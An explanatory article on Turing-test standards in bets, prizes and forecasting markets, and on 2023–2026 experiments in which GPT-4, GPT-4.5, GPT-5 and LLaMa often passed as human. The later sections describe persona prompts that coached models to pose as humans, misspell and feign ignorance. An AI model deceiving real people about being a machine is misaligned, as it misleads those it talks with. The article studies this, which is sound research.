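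According to the forum post on the silver prize, the Turing test is the hardest of the four requirements because it is the only adversarial one. A judge who finds a weakness can keep testing it, whereas an exam's questions are fixed.

### Longer tests and expert judges

Metaculus has a harder question on "general AI", with a two-hour Turing test that allows images and audio files as well as text. Judges are told to ask interesting and difficult questions that favour the humans, and to expose the machine. The system must also have the robotic skill to assemble a detailed model of a Ferrari from written instructions, and do well on tests of expert knowledge and programming. The question requires tasks that "at least some humans" can do, which is a higher bar than tasks a typical graduate can do easily.

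The criteria for this question specify the conversation in some detail but set no pass mark, either for how many judges the machine must fool or for how many humans it must match. One successful demonstration is enough if Metaculus administrators consider the test well designed, so the administrators would in effect have to decide what counts as success. As with weakly general AI, a statement from the developers or a vote of the author and two experts can resolve the question. It was still open in February 2026, according to a copy of the page in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question*.

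The most demanding conditions are those of Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022). Matthew Barnett wrote the criteria, having earlier written the question on the Kurzweil–Kapor bet. Each adjective has a definition:

- "Long" means that the machine communicates with the judges for at least two hours.
- "Informed" means that all the judges and all the human foils have an expert understanding of current AI and the ways in which it fails.
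- "Adversarial" means that the judges do their best to expose the machine, and the foils do their best to show that they are human.

The judges and foils should all understand that they are on the same side and fail together if the machine passes. This prevents bored or uncooperative foils from making the machine look good. The test may use any medium that allows communication in natural language.

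The pass mark, by contrast, is low. At least half of the judges must rate the machine as more human than at least 20% of the foils. With five foils, each of those judges need only rate it above one person. In Barnett's example, which has five foils, judges give their single best guess at the impostor, and the machine passes if at least half of them name a human, even if they name different ones.

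This is much easier to meet than it sounds. A judge who guesses at random among six witnesses will name a human five times out of six, so with ten judges guessing independently, a perfect imitation would pass more than 99% of the time. A machine can also pass while being noticeably worse than the humans. If each of the ten judges had a 40% chance of picking it out, more than twice the rate of random guessing, it would still pass about 83% of the time.

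The criteria do not fix the number of foils, and the rule is far stricter with one foil than with five. With only one, half the judges must rank the machine above that person, which is a win rate of 50% in a three-party test.

Barnett may have set a low mark because the other conditions are so hard. A machine that still fooled half of a panel of AI experts after two hours would be impressive. The question resolves when someone publishes a credible report of such a test. Metaculus administrators then judge whether the test met the criteria, and try to exclude tests that involved cheating or conflicts of interest. The question was still open in October 2025.

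Other forecasters have adjusted the formula. The forecasting group Samotsvety (2023), in predicting the arrival of AGI, kept the requirement for half of the judges but raised the share of foils from a fifth to a third. It also made the foils stronger by having the machine compete with a person in the top 5% who can consult experts on various topics. Samotsvety acknowledged that judges might still be able to unmask an AI long after it had become extremely capable and valuable, in which case the definition would date AGI too late.

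### Markets on Manifold

On Manifold, people trade on future events with play money, and any user can create a market. Several markets use criteria from Metaculus or the Kurzweil–Kapor bet, but a different person often decides the outcome.

Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* mirrors the Metaculus question on general AI and is supposed to resolve by the same criteria, but the two texts no longer match. Manifold's text requires a system to score at least 75% on every subject in a test of expert knowledge and 90% on average. In February 2026, the Metaculus page required only the average, so a system that scored below 75% on one subject could satisfy the Metaculus wording but not Manifold's.

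Manifold's *AGI When?* has looser terms. It resolves to the year in which there is an AI capable of passing a high-quality adversarial Turing test, and refers traders to Barnett's criteria or the Kurzweil–Kapor rules for what such a test would look like. Its own criteria are still a draft. Because the AI only has to be capable of passing, Manifold might have to resolve the question without anyone having held the test.

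One trader asked who was planning to run the tests, and another replied that probably nobody was, and that the best hope for settling such markets was for Kurzweil or Kapor to concede. A third pointed out that the Long Now Foundation seems committed to a session in 2029, but doubted that any company would train an AI to lie well enough to pass. Traders also argued over a result covered in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, in which judges took the language model GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. Some saw this as strong evidence that machines would soon pass the full test. Others answered that a five-minute test with ordinary participants fell far short of hours of questioning by experts.

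Manifold's *Which AI model will first pass the Longbets version* resolves to the winning model once there is an official result under the Kurzweil–Kapor bet. If Long Bets no longer exists, an equivalent test can be used instead. A similar fallback would have helped the Loebner medal question. If the outcome is ambiguous, Manifold's moderators may decide by consensus or cancel the market.

Other markets depend on one person to resolve them. Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* was based on the Metaculus question about weakly general AI. Its creator promised to resolve it to "yes" if, when it closed, he felt that a system had met the criteria. A trader asked what would happen if nobody had tried the Loebner-style test but some experts thought a machine would pass. After the creator of Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2026?* deleted their account, traders had to consider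 a proposal to tie that market to *AGI When?* instead.

Manifold's 2025 market *6. An AI system will pass the Turing test for speech* avoided these difficulties by leaving the decision to an outsider, the *Forbes* columnist Rob Toews, who had made the prediction. The market's creator promised to follow Toews's verdict even if the two disagreed, and resolved the market to "no" that December.

### The standards compared

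If the judges guessed at random, a machine exactly as convincing as the human foils would have a 56% chance of passing one trial of the Kurzweil–Kapor bet and a 69% chance of winning the Loebner silver medal. It would almost certainly pass Barnett's test with five foils and ten judges. But matching the humans is much harder over two hours of questioning by AI experts than in a 25-minute session shared with a human witness, so the pass mark alone is a poor measure of a test's difficulty.

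| Standard | Duration | Judges | Human foils | Media | Pass mark | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil–Kapor bet | 2 hours per witness | 3; expertise not specified | 3 | Text | Two of three judges say "human", and median rank equals or beats those of two of three foils | Three-person committee |
| Loebner silver medal (2018 format) | 25 minutes for one program and one human together | 4 | 4 | Text | Fools half of the judges | Contest organisers |
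| Reading contest, 2014 | 5 minutes for two witnesses together | 30 | One beside the program in each session | Text | Fools more than 30% of judges | University of Reading |
| Weakly general AI | As in a Loebner silver contest | As in a Loebner silver contest | As in a Loebner silver contest | Text | "Reliably" passes | Demonstration or developers' statement; in a dispute, the question's author and two AI experts |
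| General AI | 2 hours | Told to ask hard questions and expose the machine | Number not specified | Text, images, audio | Not specified; one success is enough | Metaculus administrators assess the test; developers' statement or a vote of the author and two AI experts can also settle it |
| Long, informed, adversarial test | At least 2 hours | AI experts; number not specified | AI experts; number not specified | Any that allow natural language | Half of the judges rate the machine above at least 20% of foils | Metaculus administrators |
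| *AGI When?* | Draft; refers to the bet and to Barnett's criteria | Same | Same | Same | Capable of passing | Manifold |

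## What did the two-party studies of 2023 and 2024 find?

In 2023, researchers began running two-party tests of language models, with one witness per conversation and far more judges than any Loebner contest had used. These studies were the first to show on a large scale how often people take a language model for a human. Their scores are easy to misread, however, and three-party experiments have since provided stronger evidence.

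### "Human or Not?"

AI21 Labs, an Israeli company that builds language models, released an online game based on the Turing test in 2023. Each player chatted for two minutes with either a stranger or a bot, then guessed which it was. Players took turns and had 20 seconds to write each message, so a chat usually consisted of four or five short messages from each side. *Human or Not?* (Jannai, Meron and colleagues, 2023) reports that over 1.5 million people played in the first month and made more than 10 million guesses.

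The bots ran on several models, including OpenAI's GPT-4 and AI21's own Jurassic-2. Persona prompts gave them names, jobs and home towns, and often bad spelling. AI21 also supplied them with local news and weather, delayed their replies to imitate typing, and had some of them leave the chat if a player was offensive. A few had sillier roles, such as a visitor from the future.

Players guessed right in 68% of games. They took 40% of the bots for humans and 27% of the humans for bots. Jannai and colleagues compare the 68% with Turing's forecast that judges would be right no more than 70% of the time, but acknowledge that he allowed five minutes. The comparison is also loose because Turing's judge had to choose between a human and a machine, whereas the 68% combines games against bots with games against people, which made up more than half of the total.

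There were too many games for chance to explain these figures, but the large sample doesn't make up for not knowing who played. People chose to take part, nobody had to register, and anyone could play as often as they liked, so keen players counted for more. Each player also had to question a partner while answering questions, and many amused themselves by imitating a bot. "As an AI language model" was among the most common phrases in the humans' messages.

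Jones and Bergen (2023), in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, add that the game had no weak machine as a control, so some of the errors may have come from inattentive players. The 60% is also an average over many different bots. The game is good evidence that people who are looking for a bot often miss it in two minutes, but it can't show how often the general public would miss GPT-4.

Players seemed to expect a machine to be polite. They recognized rude or vulgar humans as human 87% of the time, but very polite humans only 69% of the time. They identified vulgar bots as bots in only 52% of games. When a bot wrote nonsense, some players decided it was a human pretending to be a bot.

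### The public study of GPT-4

Jones and Bergen set up their own public game to fix some of these problems. Each player had a fixed role, as either judge or witness, games lasted up to five minutes, and ELIZA served as a control. They recruited volunteers through social media. After discarding 2,104 games in which the judge had met machines three times in a row, and a few in which the judge knew the witness, they analysed 4,730 games.

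The researchers tested 45 machine witnesses built on GPT-4 or the older GPT-3.5. Each had its own combination of persona prompt and temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's wording is. An algorithm gave more games to the witnesses that were doing well, so the best one played 855 games and the worst GPT-4 witness only 18. The lowest scores are therefore the least reliable.

Judges called the best AI witness, a version of GPT-4 codenamed Dragon, human in 49.7% of its games, and called the human witnesses human in 66% of theirs. Dragon was prompted to be young and a bit sassy, to type mostly in lowercase with plenty of mistakes, to admit that it didn't know much, and not to try very hard to seem human.

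Other prompts did much worse. GPT-4's scores ranged from 6% to 49.7%, and GPT-3.5's from 5% to 20%. ELIZA, at 22%, beat every version of GPT-3.5 and several of GPT-4. Jones and Bergen suggest that ELIZA benefited from not being wordy or eager to help, traits people associate with language models. Some judges thought it was too bad to be a modern AI.

Small changes could matter a great deal. Dragon's prompt was a light edit of one that had scored 39%, with an instruction to be less informal. With the same prompt and a lower temperature, GPT-4 scored 30%. A prompt from AI21's game scored only 21% here, about half the average for the bots in AI21's game, though this was over just 43 games. Each score therefore applies only to GPT-4 with a particular prompt in a particular game.

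The comparison between Dragon and the humans was also slightly uneven, because judges improved with practice and 709 of Dragon's 855 games were the judge's first, compared with 308 of the 793 games with human witnesses. In first games alone, Dragon scored 51% and humans 63%. That narrows the gap from 16 points to 12, which is still too large to be due to chance. But some of the human witnesses pretended to be machines for fun, which may have lowered the human score.

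Jones and Bergen called the result ambiguous. Dragon had reached 50% but scored lower than the humans, and the researchers had tried many prompts to find the one it used. They proposed to test Dragon again under stricter conditions.

### The controlled study

For the follow-up, *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2024) recruited participants on Prolific, a website where researchers pay people to take part in studies. They registered their hypotheses and analyses in advance, so they could not pick a convenient pass mark after seeing the data. About 100 people were human witnesses. Another 402 were judges, and each played one game of up to five minutes with a randomly assigned type of witness: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, ELIZA or a human. Each type played 100 or 101 games.

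Both language models used Dragon's prompt, changed slightly to describe the witness as a Prolific worker and to include recent news, such as the Super Bowl score and the top songs in the charts. The software delayed each reply by about 0.3 seconds per character, plus time for reading and thinking, so that speed would not reveal the machine.

Under the registered rule, GPT-4 would pass if ELIZA scored significantly below 50% and GPT-4 did not. Judges called GPT-4 human in 54% of games, GPT-3.5 in 50%, ELIZA in 22% and real people in 67%, so GPT-4 passed. With only 100 games, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 63%. Judges who took GPT-4 for a human were 73% confident on average, so most of them were probably not just guessing.

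GPT-3.5 did better than expected. Jones and Bergen had predicted that GPT-4 would beat it, but the difference was not significant. In the public study, GPT-3.5 had scored 14% with almost the same prompt, although in only 28 games. A newer version of the model, the revised prompt and a different group of judges may all have contributed to the higher score.

Judges who said they knew something about language models were more accurate in the public study, but not in the controlled study. The most common approach was small talk, which 36% of judges tried. Those who asked about logic or mathematics were right 78% of the time. That doesn't prove that such questions work, because the judges who thought of asking them may have been better at the task anyway.

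### Where the figure of 77% comes from

In their 2026 paper on three-party tests, Jones and Bergen cite a two-party study in which judges took GPT-4 for a human 54% of the time and GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, 77% of the time. The 77% figure comes from a replication, not from the experiment on Prolific. Jones, Rathi and colleagues (2025) added the replication to the expanded version of *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, published in June 2025.

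The judges in the replication were undergraduates. They rated GPT-4o, given the same prompt, as human in 77% of games, compared with 71% for real people. It was the first of these two-party experiments in which the machine scored higher than the humans.

The judges changed as well as the model, so the rise from 54% to 77% doesn't cleanly measure progress between models. But the score for real people rose by only four points, from 67% to 71%, so a greater willingness to say "human" probably explains little of the machine's 23-point gain. In the expanded version, Jones and colleagues also qualified the 2024 paper's claim to be the first robust demonstration that a machine could pass an interactive two-party test, adding "on some interpretations".

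### Why 54% was not a tie

The title of the 2024 paper overstates its main result. Judges called real people human 67% of the time and GPT-4 54% of the time, a statistically significant difference (*p* = 0.017). If they could not distinguish GPT-4 from a human, they would have called both human equally often. Jones and Bergen had predicted that humans would score higher.

If half the witnesses are human and half are machines, judges' accuracy in telling them apart depends only on the gap between the rate at which they call humans human (*h*) and the rate at which they call machines human (*m*). They are right about humans at rate *h* and about machines at rate 1 − *m*, so their overall accuracy is the average of the two, ½ + (*h* − *m*)/2. For GPT-4 in the controlled study, the gap is 13 points, so the accuracy is 56.5%, which is poor but better than guessing.

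| Study | Machine | Machine called human | Humans called human | Gap (points) | Accuracy with an even mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jannai and colleagues, 2023 | All bots | 40% | 73% | 33 | 66.5% |
| Jones and Bergen, public study | GPT-4, best prompt | 49.7% | 66% | 16 | 58% |
| Same | GPT-3.5, best prompt | 20% | 66% | 46 | 73% |
| Same | ELIZA | 22% | 66% | 44 | 72% |
| Jones and Bergen, controlled study | GPT-4 | 54% | 67% | 13 | 56.5% |
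| Same | GPT-3.5 | 50% | 67% | 17 | 58.5% |
| Same | ELIZA | 22% | 67% | 45 | 72.5% |
| Jones and colleagues, replication | GPT-4o | 77% | 71% | −6 | 47% |

Jones and Bergen defend the 50% mark by arguing that judges at that level identify the machine no better than chance. But judges in a two-party test don't have to say "human" half the time, so a machine's score also depends on how trusting they are.

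The judges in the controlled study said "human" in about 48% of games, although only a quarter of their witnesses were human. About 65% of those "human" verdicts were about machines. The judges knew from the instructions only that they would meet either a human or an AI at random. If they had known that three-quarters of the witnesses were machines, they would have had good reason to say "machine" more often, and every witness's score would probably have fallen.

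In the public study, by contrast, Jones and Bergen noticed "a general bias toward AI judgements". They thought judges may have suspected that few other people were online, or may have particularly disliked the idea of being fooled.

A standard statistic called *d*′ ("d-prime") separates how well judges can tell two things apart from their readiness to give one answer. Jones and Bergen used it to compare individual judges in the public study, but it can also be applied to the totals from the controlled one. Imagine that each witness makes a more or less human impression, which varies from game to game along a bell curve, and that the judge says "human" whenever the impression is strong enough. Then *d*′ is the distance between the averages for humans and for machines, in standard deviations:

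*d*′ = *Z*(*h*) − *Z*(*m*)

Here *Z* converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve. If judges cannot tell the machine from a human, *d*′ is zero. For GPT-4 it is 0.44 − 0.10 = 0.34, and for ELIZA it is 0.44 + 0.77 = 1.21.

Now keep those distances fixed and change only how strong an impression the judges require. If they became trusting enough to call 85% of real people human, or suspicious enough to call only 50% human, the scores would be as follows:

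| Judges | Humans | GPT-4 | ELIZA |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the study | 67% | 54% | 22% |
| More trusting | 85% | 76% | 43% |
| More suspicious | 50% | 37% | 11% |

The judges in all three rows are equally good at telling humans from machines, but GPT-4 would have passed only with those in the first row. Its score would have been significantly below 50% with suspicious judges. Trusting judges would have given it a much higher score, but ELIZA's 43% would no longer have been significantly below 50% in 100 games. GPT-4 could not have passed in that case, because the control would have failed under the registered rule.

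Similarly, very polite players of "Human or Not?" called 81% of humans and 48% of bots human, compared with 73% and 40% for players in general. The gap is 33 points in both cases, so the polite players were no worse at telling the two apart but were more likely to say "human". Rude players called 76% of humans and 36% of bots human. Their 40-point gap shows that they were better at telling the two apart, perhaps because rudeness provoked more revealing replies.

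Real people's scores are therefore a better benchmark for a machine than 50%. Jones and Bergen worried that this comparison might be unfair to the machine, which has to deceive the judge while the human only has to be honest. Their objection is reasonable if the aim is to credit the machine with intelligence, but it doesn't affect whether judges can tell machines from people.

The human score also changes between experiments. It falls if the human witnesses are bored or joking, and Jones and Bergen expect it to fall as machines improve, because judges who think a machine could have written anything will more often mistake a person for one. A machine's score in one experiment therefore can't be compared with the human score from another.

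## What did the three-party experiments published in 2025 and 2026 find?

Three-party tests avoid most of the problems that trusting or suspicious judges cause in two-party tests. They also set a fixed target of 50% for the machine. Giunti (2025), in *ChatGPT-4 and Other LLMs in the Turing Test*, points out that the machine and the people can do equally well only if each side wins half the games.

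The main evidence comes from Jones and Bergen's *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, released as a preprint on March 31, 2025, and published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in May 2026. When the preprint came out, Jones called it "pretty strong evidence" that language models pass, according to Live Science's *GPT-4.5 is the first AI model to pass an authentic Turing test*. The published version adds a study with longer conversations, bringing the total to 489 participants. In earlier three-party experiments with older models, judges identified the machine more than 90% of the time.

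### How the games worked

Jones and Bergen first ran the experiment with 126 psychology undergraduates at UC San Diego, who received course credit, and then repeated it with 158 paid workers from Prolific. The students averaged 21 years old and the Prolific workers 39. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance for both groups.

Each person was due to play eight games, four as judge and four as the human witness, in random order. The judge saw a split screen with a person on one side and a machine on the other, and started both conversations. Judge and witness then took turns, with at most 300 characters per message, and neither witness could see what the other wrote. The software delayed the machine's replies in proportion to the length of the messages. After five minutes, or earlier if the judge was ready, the judge chose the witness who seemed human, rated their confidence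 and gave a reason. Judges did not find out whether they had been right. They had no financial incentive to be accurate, though Jones and Bergen suggest offering one in future experiments.

The analysis covered 1,023 games after exclusions. The median game lasted 4.2 minutes and ran to eight messages. The message count seems to be per conversation, so a typical judge read only about four replies from each witness before deciding.

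The machine witnesses were GPT-4.5, a large OpenAI model released in early 2025, and LLaMa-3.1-405B, which Meta lets anyone download, each with and without a persona prompt, plus GPT-4o and ELIZA as baselines. Software picked the opponents at random, but ensured that anyone who judged four games met GPT-4.5 with the persona once, LLaMa with the persona once, one of the two models without it, and either ELIZA or GPT-4o. A few gullible judges therefore could not have supplied most of GPT-4.5's wins.

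### The persona prompt

Even the models without a persona had some help. They were told in their prompt that they were about to take part in a Turing test and that their goal was to convince the judge they were human. The prompt also included the instructions given to human players, a description of the screen, news from after the model's training, and facts the players would all know, such as the pay for the online study or the psychology courses on offer that term.

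The persona prompt added an instruction to play a rather introverted young person who knows a lot about internet culture and uses slang. Jones and Bergen chose it after a pilot study of five prompts and seven language models, in which this prompt, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa did best. They then tested that prompt and those two models in new games, so lucky results in the pilot could not have inflated the final scores.

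Writing such a prompt takes some trial and error. In Popular Science's *ChatGPT passed the Turing Test. Now what?*, Jones said that one of the main challenges was stopping the model from doing things ChatGPT does, such as always writing in complete sentences. Getting realistic spelling mistakes was harder. A model told to try hard to make them put one in every word, and they didn't look like the mistakes people make by hitting the wrong key.

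### The five-minute results

The table gives each machine's win rate.

| Machine witness | Undergraduates | Online workers | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% (74 of 107) | 76% (111 of 147) | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona | 45% (49 of 108) | 65% (90 of 139) | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, no persona | 26% (14 of 53) | 47% (33 of 70) | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 28% (18 of 65) | 42% (32 of 76) | 36% |
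| ELIZA | 18% (11 of 60) | 27% (20 of 73) | 23% |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 17% (9 of 54) | 25% (18 of 71) | 21% |

(The combined percentages are the ones in the paper. Its counts for GPT-4.5 without a persona and for GPT-4o come to 35.5% and 21.6%.)

Judges identified GPT-4.5 with the persona, rather than the real person, as the human in 185 of 254 games, which puts its true win rate between about 67% and 78%. The rate was significantly above 50% in each group separately.

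LLaMa's result is mixed. With the persona, it clearly beat the online workers but possibly lost to the students, winning 45% of its games against them. The 19-point gap between the groups is very unlikely to be chance (*p* is about 0.002), so the average of 56% doesn't describe either group. UC San Diego's announcement of the study nevertheless called that 56% statistically indistinguishable from the humans' score. The paper's abstract also slightly overstates the results when it says that three AI systems had a pass rate of at least 50%, since LLaMa's was lower among the students.

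The students were better judges overall. They picked the real person in 61% of their games, while the online workers did so in 47%, slightly worse than chance. Jones and Bergen suggest that the students could draw on shared knowledge, such as current slang and where to eat lunch on campus. The students also asked more questions about logic and mathematics, while the online workers more often asked about emotions or tried to get the witness to say something taboo. The choice of questions can't fully explain the gap, because the students did better with all but one type of question. Even so, the students chose GPT-4.5 over a fellow student as the human more than two-thirds of the time.

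GPT-4o scored 21% here but 77% in the two-party replication, probably mainly because here it had no persona. In *Judging the Judges*, Rathi, Bergen and Jones had 50 people read transcripts of the two-party games behind the 77% figure and decide whether each witness was human. The readers called GPT-4o human 84% of the time when it had a persona that wrote informally and misspelled words, and 30% when its prompt only told it to persuade the judge.

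### The fifteen-minute replication

Critics could reasonably say that five minutes, split between two conversations, gave judges too little time to identify the human. Jones and Bergen therefore ran a third study, in which 205 more people from Prolific played 396 games that lasted 15 minutes each, and judges could not stop early. The median conversation was 22 messages long, so a typical judge saw about eleven replies from each witness.

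OpenAI had phased out GPT-4.5 by then, so GPT-5 took its place, with the same persona prompt. No one can now easily repeat the most striking result, the 73%, on the model that produced it.

| Machine witness | Wins | Win rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, persona | 89 of 150 | 59% | 51.5% to 67.2% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona | 84 of 151 | 56% | 47.7% to 63.6% |
| ELIZA | 16 of 95 | 17% | 9.3% to 24.4% |

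The intervals come from a standard approximation. GPT-5 won 89 of 150 games, a proportion of 0.593. The standard error is √(0.593 × 0.407 / 150) = 0.040, and the interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or 7.9 points, on each side. GPT-5's true win rate could be anywhere from just over half to about two in three. Jones and Bergen call its lead over the humans marginally significant, with a *p* value of 0.023 that rises to 0.05 after they correct for multiple comparisons. The interval should be slightly wider, because it treats every game as independent. Each human foil was due to appear in two games, so one unusually robotic person could account for two of GPT-5's wins.

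ELIZA's low score suggests that these judges were paying attention. Judging by that score, they guessed in at most about a third of their games, compared with at most 55% for the online workers in the five-minute study.

Jones and Bergen conclude that the original findings don't depend on time pressure. Neither model fell below 50% in the longer games, which supports that conclusion, but the extra time may still have mattered. LLaMa, the only language model that played both versions with the persona, scored 56% in each, but the five-minute figure includes students. Among online workers, the only group in the longer study, LLaMa went from 65% in five minutes to 56% in fifteen. The drop could be chance (*p* is about 0.11), but it fits Jones and Bergen's finding that, in the five-minute games, judges facing LLaMa did better the longer the game went on. GPT-5's 59% is also well short of the 76%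 that GPT-4.5 scored against online workers in five minutes, although the model changed as well as the time.

Other evidence suggests that longer conversations don't help judges. In the fifteen-minute study, judges who exchanged more messages were no more accurate. In the five-minute games against ELIZA, judges were less accurate in longer games, perhaps because those who quickly recognized it as a machine stopped early. More time may help judges identify some machines but not others. Fifteen minutes is also much less than the two hours per witness that the Kurzweil–Kapor bet requires.

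### When "not significantly below 50%" is a pass

Jones and Bergen use the usual rule, under which a machine passes if its win rate is not significantly below 50% while ELIZA's is significantly below it. Such a pass means little if there are too few games. Giunti warns against reading too much into a much smaller three-party experiment, in which judges identified GPT-4 in nine games out of ten. Those results were compatible with a very wide range of true rates, so they showed little about how close GPT-4 had come to seeming human. For Giunti, passing requires a true probability of at least 50%, and the observed percentages are only evidence about that probability.

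LLaMa won 49 of its 108 games with the students, five fewer than half. If judges were choosing at random, the number of wins would have a standard deviation of √108 / 2 = 5.2, so a shortfall of five is ordinary. (Jones and Bergen give a *p* value of 0.08, but their *z* score of −0.96 corresponds to about 0.17 in a one-sided test. Neither value is significant.) The 95% interval for LLaMa's true win rate runs from 36% to 55%, which includes both 50%, the score of a perfect match, and 40%, which would mean that the students could pick out the machine 60% of the time.

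An experiment with 108 games would often pass a machine whose true win rate is somewhat below 50%. A simple test at the usual 5% significance level fails the machine only if it wins 45 games or fewer. A machine with a true win rate of 45% would pass nearly three-quarters of the time, and one with a rate of 40% about a third of the time.

The results for models without a persona are further evidence that the rule for passing is weak. Among the online workers, GPT-4.5 without the persona won 42% of its 76 games. This was not significantly below 50%, so by the rule it was as good as a human. But it was also not significantly above the 27% won by ELIZA, a program from the 1960s. The sensible conclusion is that 76 games are too few to distinguish GPT-4.5 from either. Jones and Bergen don't claim that it passed, and say only that the models did not robustly pass without the persona.

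A better way to test for a tie is to decide beforehand what shortfall would be too small to matter, then play enough games to rule out a larger one. If a machine is truly as convincing as people are, researchers would need about 155 games for an 80% chance of showing that it is no more than ten points behind, and about 620 games for five points. The 108 five-minute games that LLaMa played against students can't rule out a shortfall of ten points. Its 151 fifteen-minute games with online workers are stronger evidence that it keeps up with people, because it won more than half of them and the lower end of its interval is just under 48%.

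None of this affects the GPT-4.5 result. Jones and Bergen also tested the stricter hypothesis that a machine would win significantly more than half its games, and GPT-4.5 with the persona did so in both groups. This is positive evidence from many games and doesn't rely on a failure to find a difference. Giunti writes that the result, if confirmed, would be the first experimental demonstration that a machine had passed by his standard. GPT-5's 59% is weaker evidence of the same kind.

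### What the judges asked

Jones and Bergen sorted the games by what the judges asked, and a game could fall into several categories. Most judges made small talk. They asked about the witness's day, job or other personal details in 61% of games, and about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in 50%. Judges asked outright whether the witness was human in 19% of games. They tested the witness's awareness of its situation, such as the weather or the layout of the screen, in 13%, and its knowledge or reasoning in 12%. Turing's examples included chess and arithmetic, so he may have expected more questions that tested knowledge or reasoning.

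The judges who did best said something strange, such as a string of random letters, or tried to make the machine ignore its instructions. Few judges did either, and as with the logic questions in the two-party study, these methods may not have caused the better results.

Questions about the weather and about human experience were among the least useful. This counts somewhat against Kapor's argument that a clever judge could expose a machine by asking about experiences it had never had. Jones and Bergen point out that language models learn from a great deal of writing about such things, including what it is like to be in love or to feel the wind on one's face. But a casual question followed by one short answer is a much weaker test than Kapor had in mind, and these judges rarely had time for a second one.

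Judges most often explained their verdicts by citing the witness's writing style (27%), such as a typo, or how the conversation flowed (23%). Many cited only a feeling, and few mentioned knowledge or reasoning. Verdicts were most often correct when judges cited something the witness didn't know or how it handled questions, such as always asking one back. One judge decided that a witness was human because any AI would have known the answer, so a modern machine sometimes has to appear ignorant to pass.

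People who said they knew a lot about language models did no better at the test than anyone else. Neither did people who used chatbots often, and age made no difference. A few other survey answers predicted accuracy in one group but not the other. For example, students who thought they had done well generally had, but this was not true of the online workers. With so many survey questions, some such results would turn up by chance. In the fifteen-minute study, none of these characteristics had a significant effect. Rathi and colleagues also found that knowledge of language models made no difference to people reading transcripts.

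Expertise may still help judges. The participants were students and online workers who rated their own knowledge, and probably few of them had studied how these models fail. Jones and Bergen propose recruiting experts in AI or psychology, and letting judges practise with feedback, to find out whether anyone can reliably tell the models from people.

### Did the prompt do the work?

The most common objection to the study is that the persona prompt's writers deserve the credit. Marcus, in *AI has (sort of) passed the Turing Test*, argued that the machine had to be coached to play a slangy young introvert and that its success, like Eugene Goostman's, still depended largely on tricks. Without the coaching, he wrote, ChatGPT lost to ELIZA. He added that a machine that can fool people for a few minutes may not be able to fool a trained judge for hours. More than a year later, *Identity from the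 Outside* (2026), a paper on AI copies of particular people, made a similar point about the prompt. It also noted that the judges didn't know the witnesses and weren't chosen for their skill at exposing machines.

Marcus is right about the coaching and the judges, but his comparison with ELIZA needs some qualification. GPT-4o scored 21% to ELIZA's 23%, which is effectively a tie. GPT-4.5 without the persona scored 36%. That was not significantly better than ELIZA in either group alone, but the difference was significant when the two groups were combined (*p* is about 0.03).

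Jones and Bergen reply that every AI system needs instructions of some kind. A person wrote the rules that ELIZA follows, and nobody thinks this disqualifies it from the test. A language model with no prompt would fail for a trivial reason, such as saying that it was an AI. Developers could also train a model to adopt a persona by default, and Jones and Bergen don't think anyone should draw a different conclusion from that model's success.

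This is a good answer to the claim that a prompted machine doesn't count, since the bets and prizes let programmers prepare their entrants as they like. It doesn't settle how much the model and the prompt each contributed, but the results help. Without the persona, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa scored almost the same. With the same persona instructions, GPT-4.5 gained 37 points and LLaMa only 18, so both the prompt and the model mattered a great deal. Jones told Popular Science that very large models tend to have better social skills, and that GPT-4.5 was rumoured to be one of the largest.

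Jones and Bergen concede that the models could not work out for themselves how to seem human, even though they knew they were in a Turing test and had a good deal of background information. In UC San Diego's announcement, Bergen said that the models can appear humanlike but may be less able "to figure out what it would take". A person playing the game would not need to be told to leave out some punctuation. But Jones described the prompting as relatively easy, so the need for it does little to protect someone who meets such a machine online.

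It is also unclear how much the results depend on this prompt. Earlier work had found that many prompts did reasonably well, but Jones and Bergen tested only one persona in the main experiment, and they call for more research on which features of a prompt affect the results.

Their answer to the charge that machines win through superficial tricks is less convincing. They argue that superficial faults might make a machine lose, but that such tricks alone can't make it win, because in each game it has to seem more human than a real person. That would follow if judges compared the two on something deeper. But judges most often gave style as their reason, and a machine that types casually could beat a person who types neatly on style alone. Beating a person in the three-party test therefore doesn't guarantee that the machine did so by being good at anything that matters.

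### How a machine can beat real people

Judges mistook GPT-4.5 for the human in 73% of games, so reversing their verdicts would give the right answer in 73%. In that sense, they could tell the machine from the person quite well, but usually misidentified which was which.

Jones and Bergen explain this by noting that judges can't observe how human a witness is. They can only compare the witness with their own ideas of how people and AIs behave. A machine can fit a judge's idea of a person better than a real person does, and a real person may happen to fit the judge's idea of an AI. In one transcript that Rathi and colleagues reproduce, a judge was completely confident that a human witness was an AI, partly because the witness had talked about bringing chips and guacamole to a Thanksgiving party with friends. Another judge was just as confident that GPT-4o was human because it wrote "hbu" and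 "prob".

Real people also differ in how human they seem, so Jones and Bergen see no contradiction in a machine seeming more human than most of them, just as a machine might write better code than most people. The readers in Rathi and colleagues' experiment, who had taken no part in the conversations, had the same preference as the three-party judges. They called GPT-4o with the informal persona human 84% of the time and real people 73% of the time, a significant difference.

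The preprint said that to succeed, a machine must appear more human than every real person it meets. The published paper says it must appear more human than half of them, which is correct for a pass mark of 50%.

The human foils were also at a disadvantage. They knew they had to convince the judge, but only GPT-4.5 had been given the best of several tested ways to do it. Jones and Bergen suggest that people might have equalled its score if they too had played an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang. A future experiment could test this by giving half the foils the persona prompt. If GPT-4.5's win rate against those foils fell to 50%, its lead over ordinary people would have come from the persona prompt, whereas a rate still near 73% would mean that it was better than people at playing the part.

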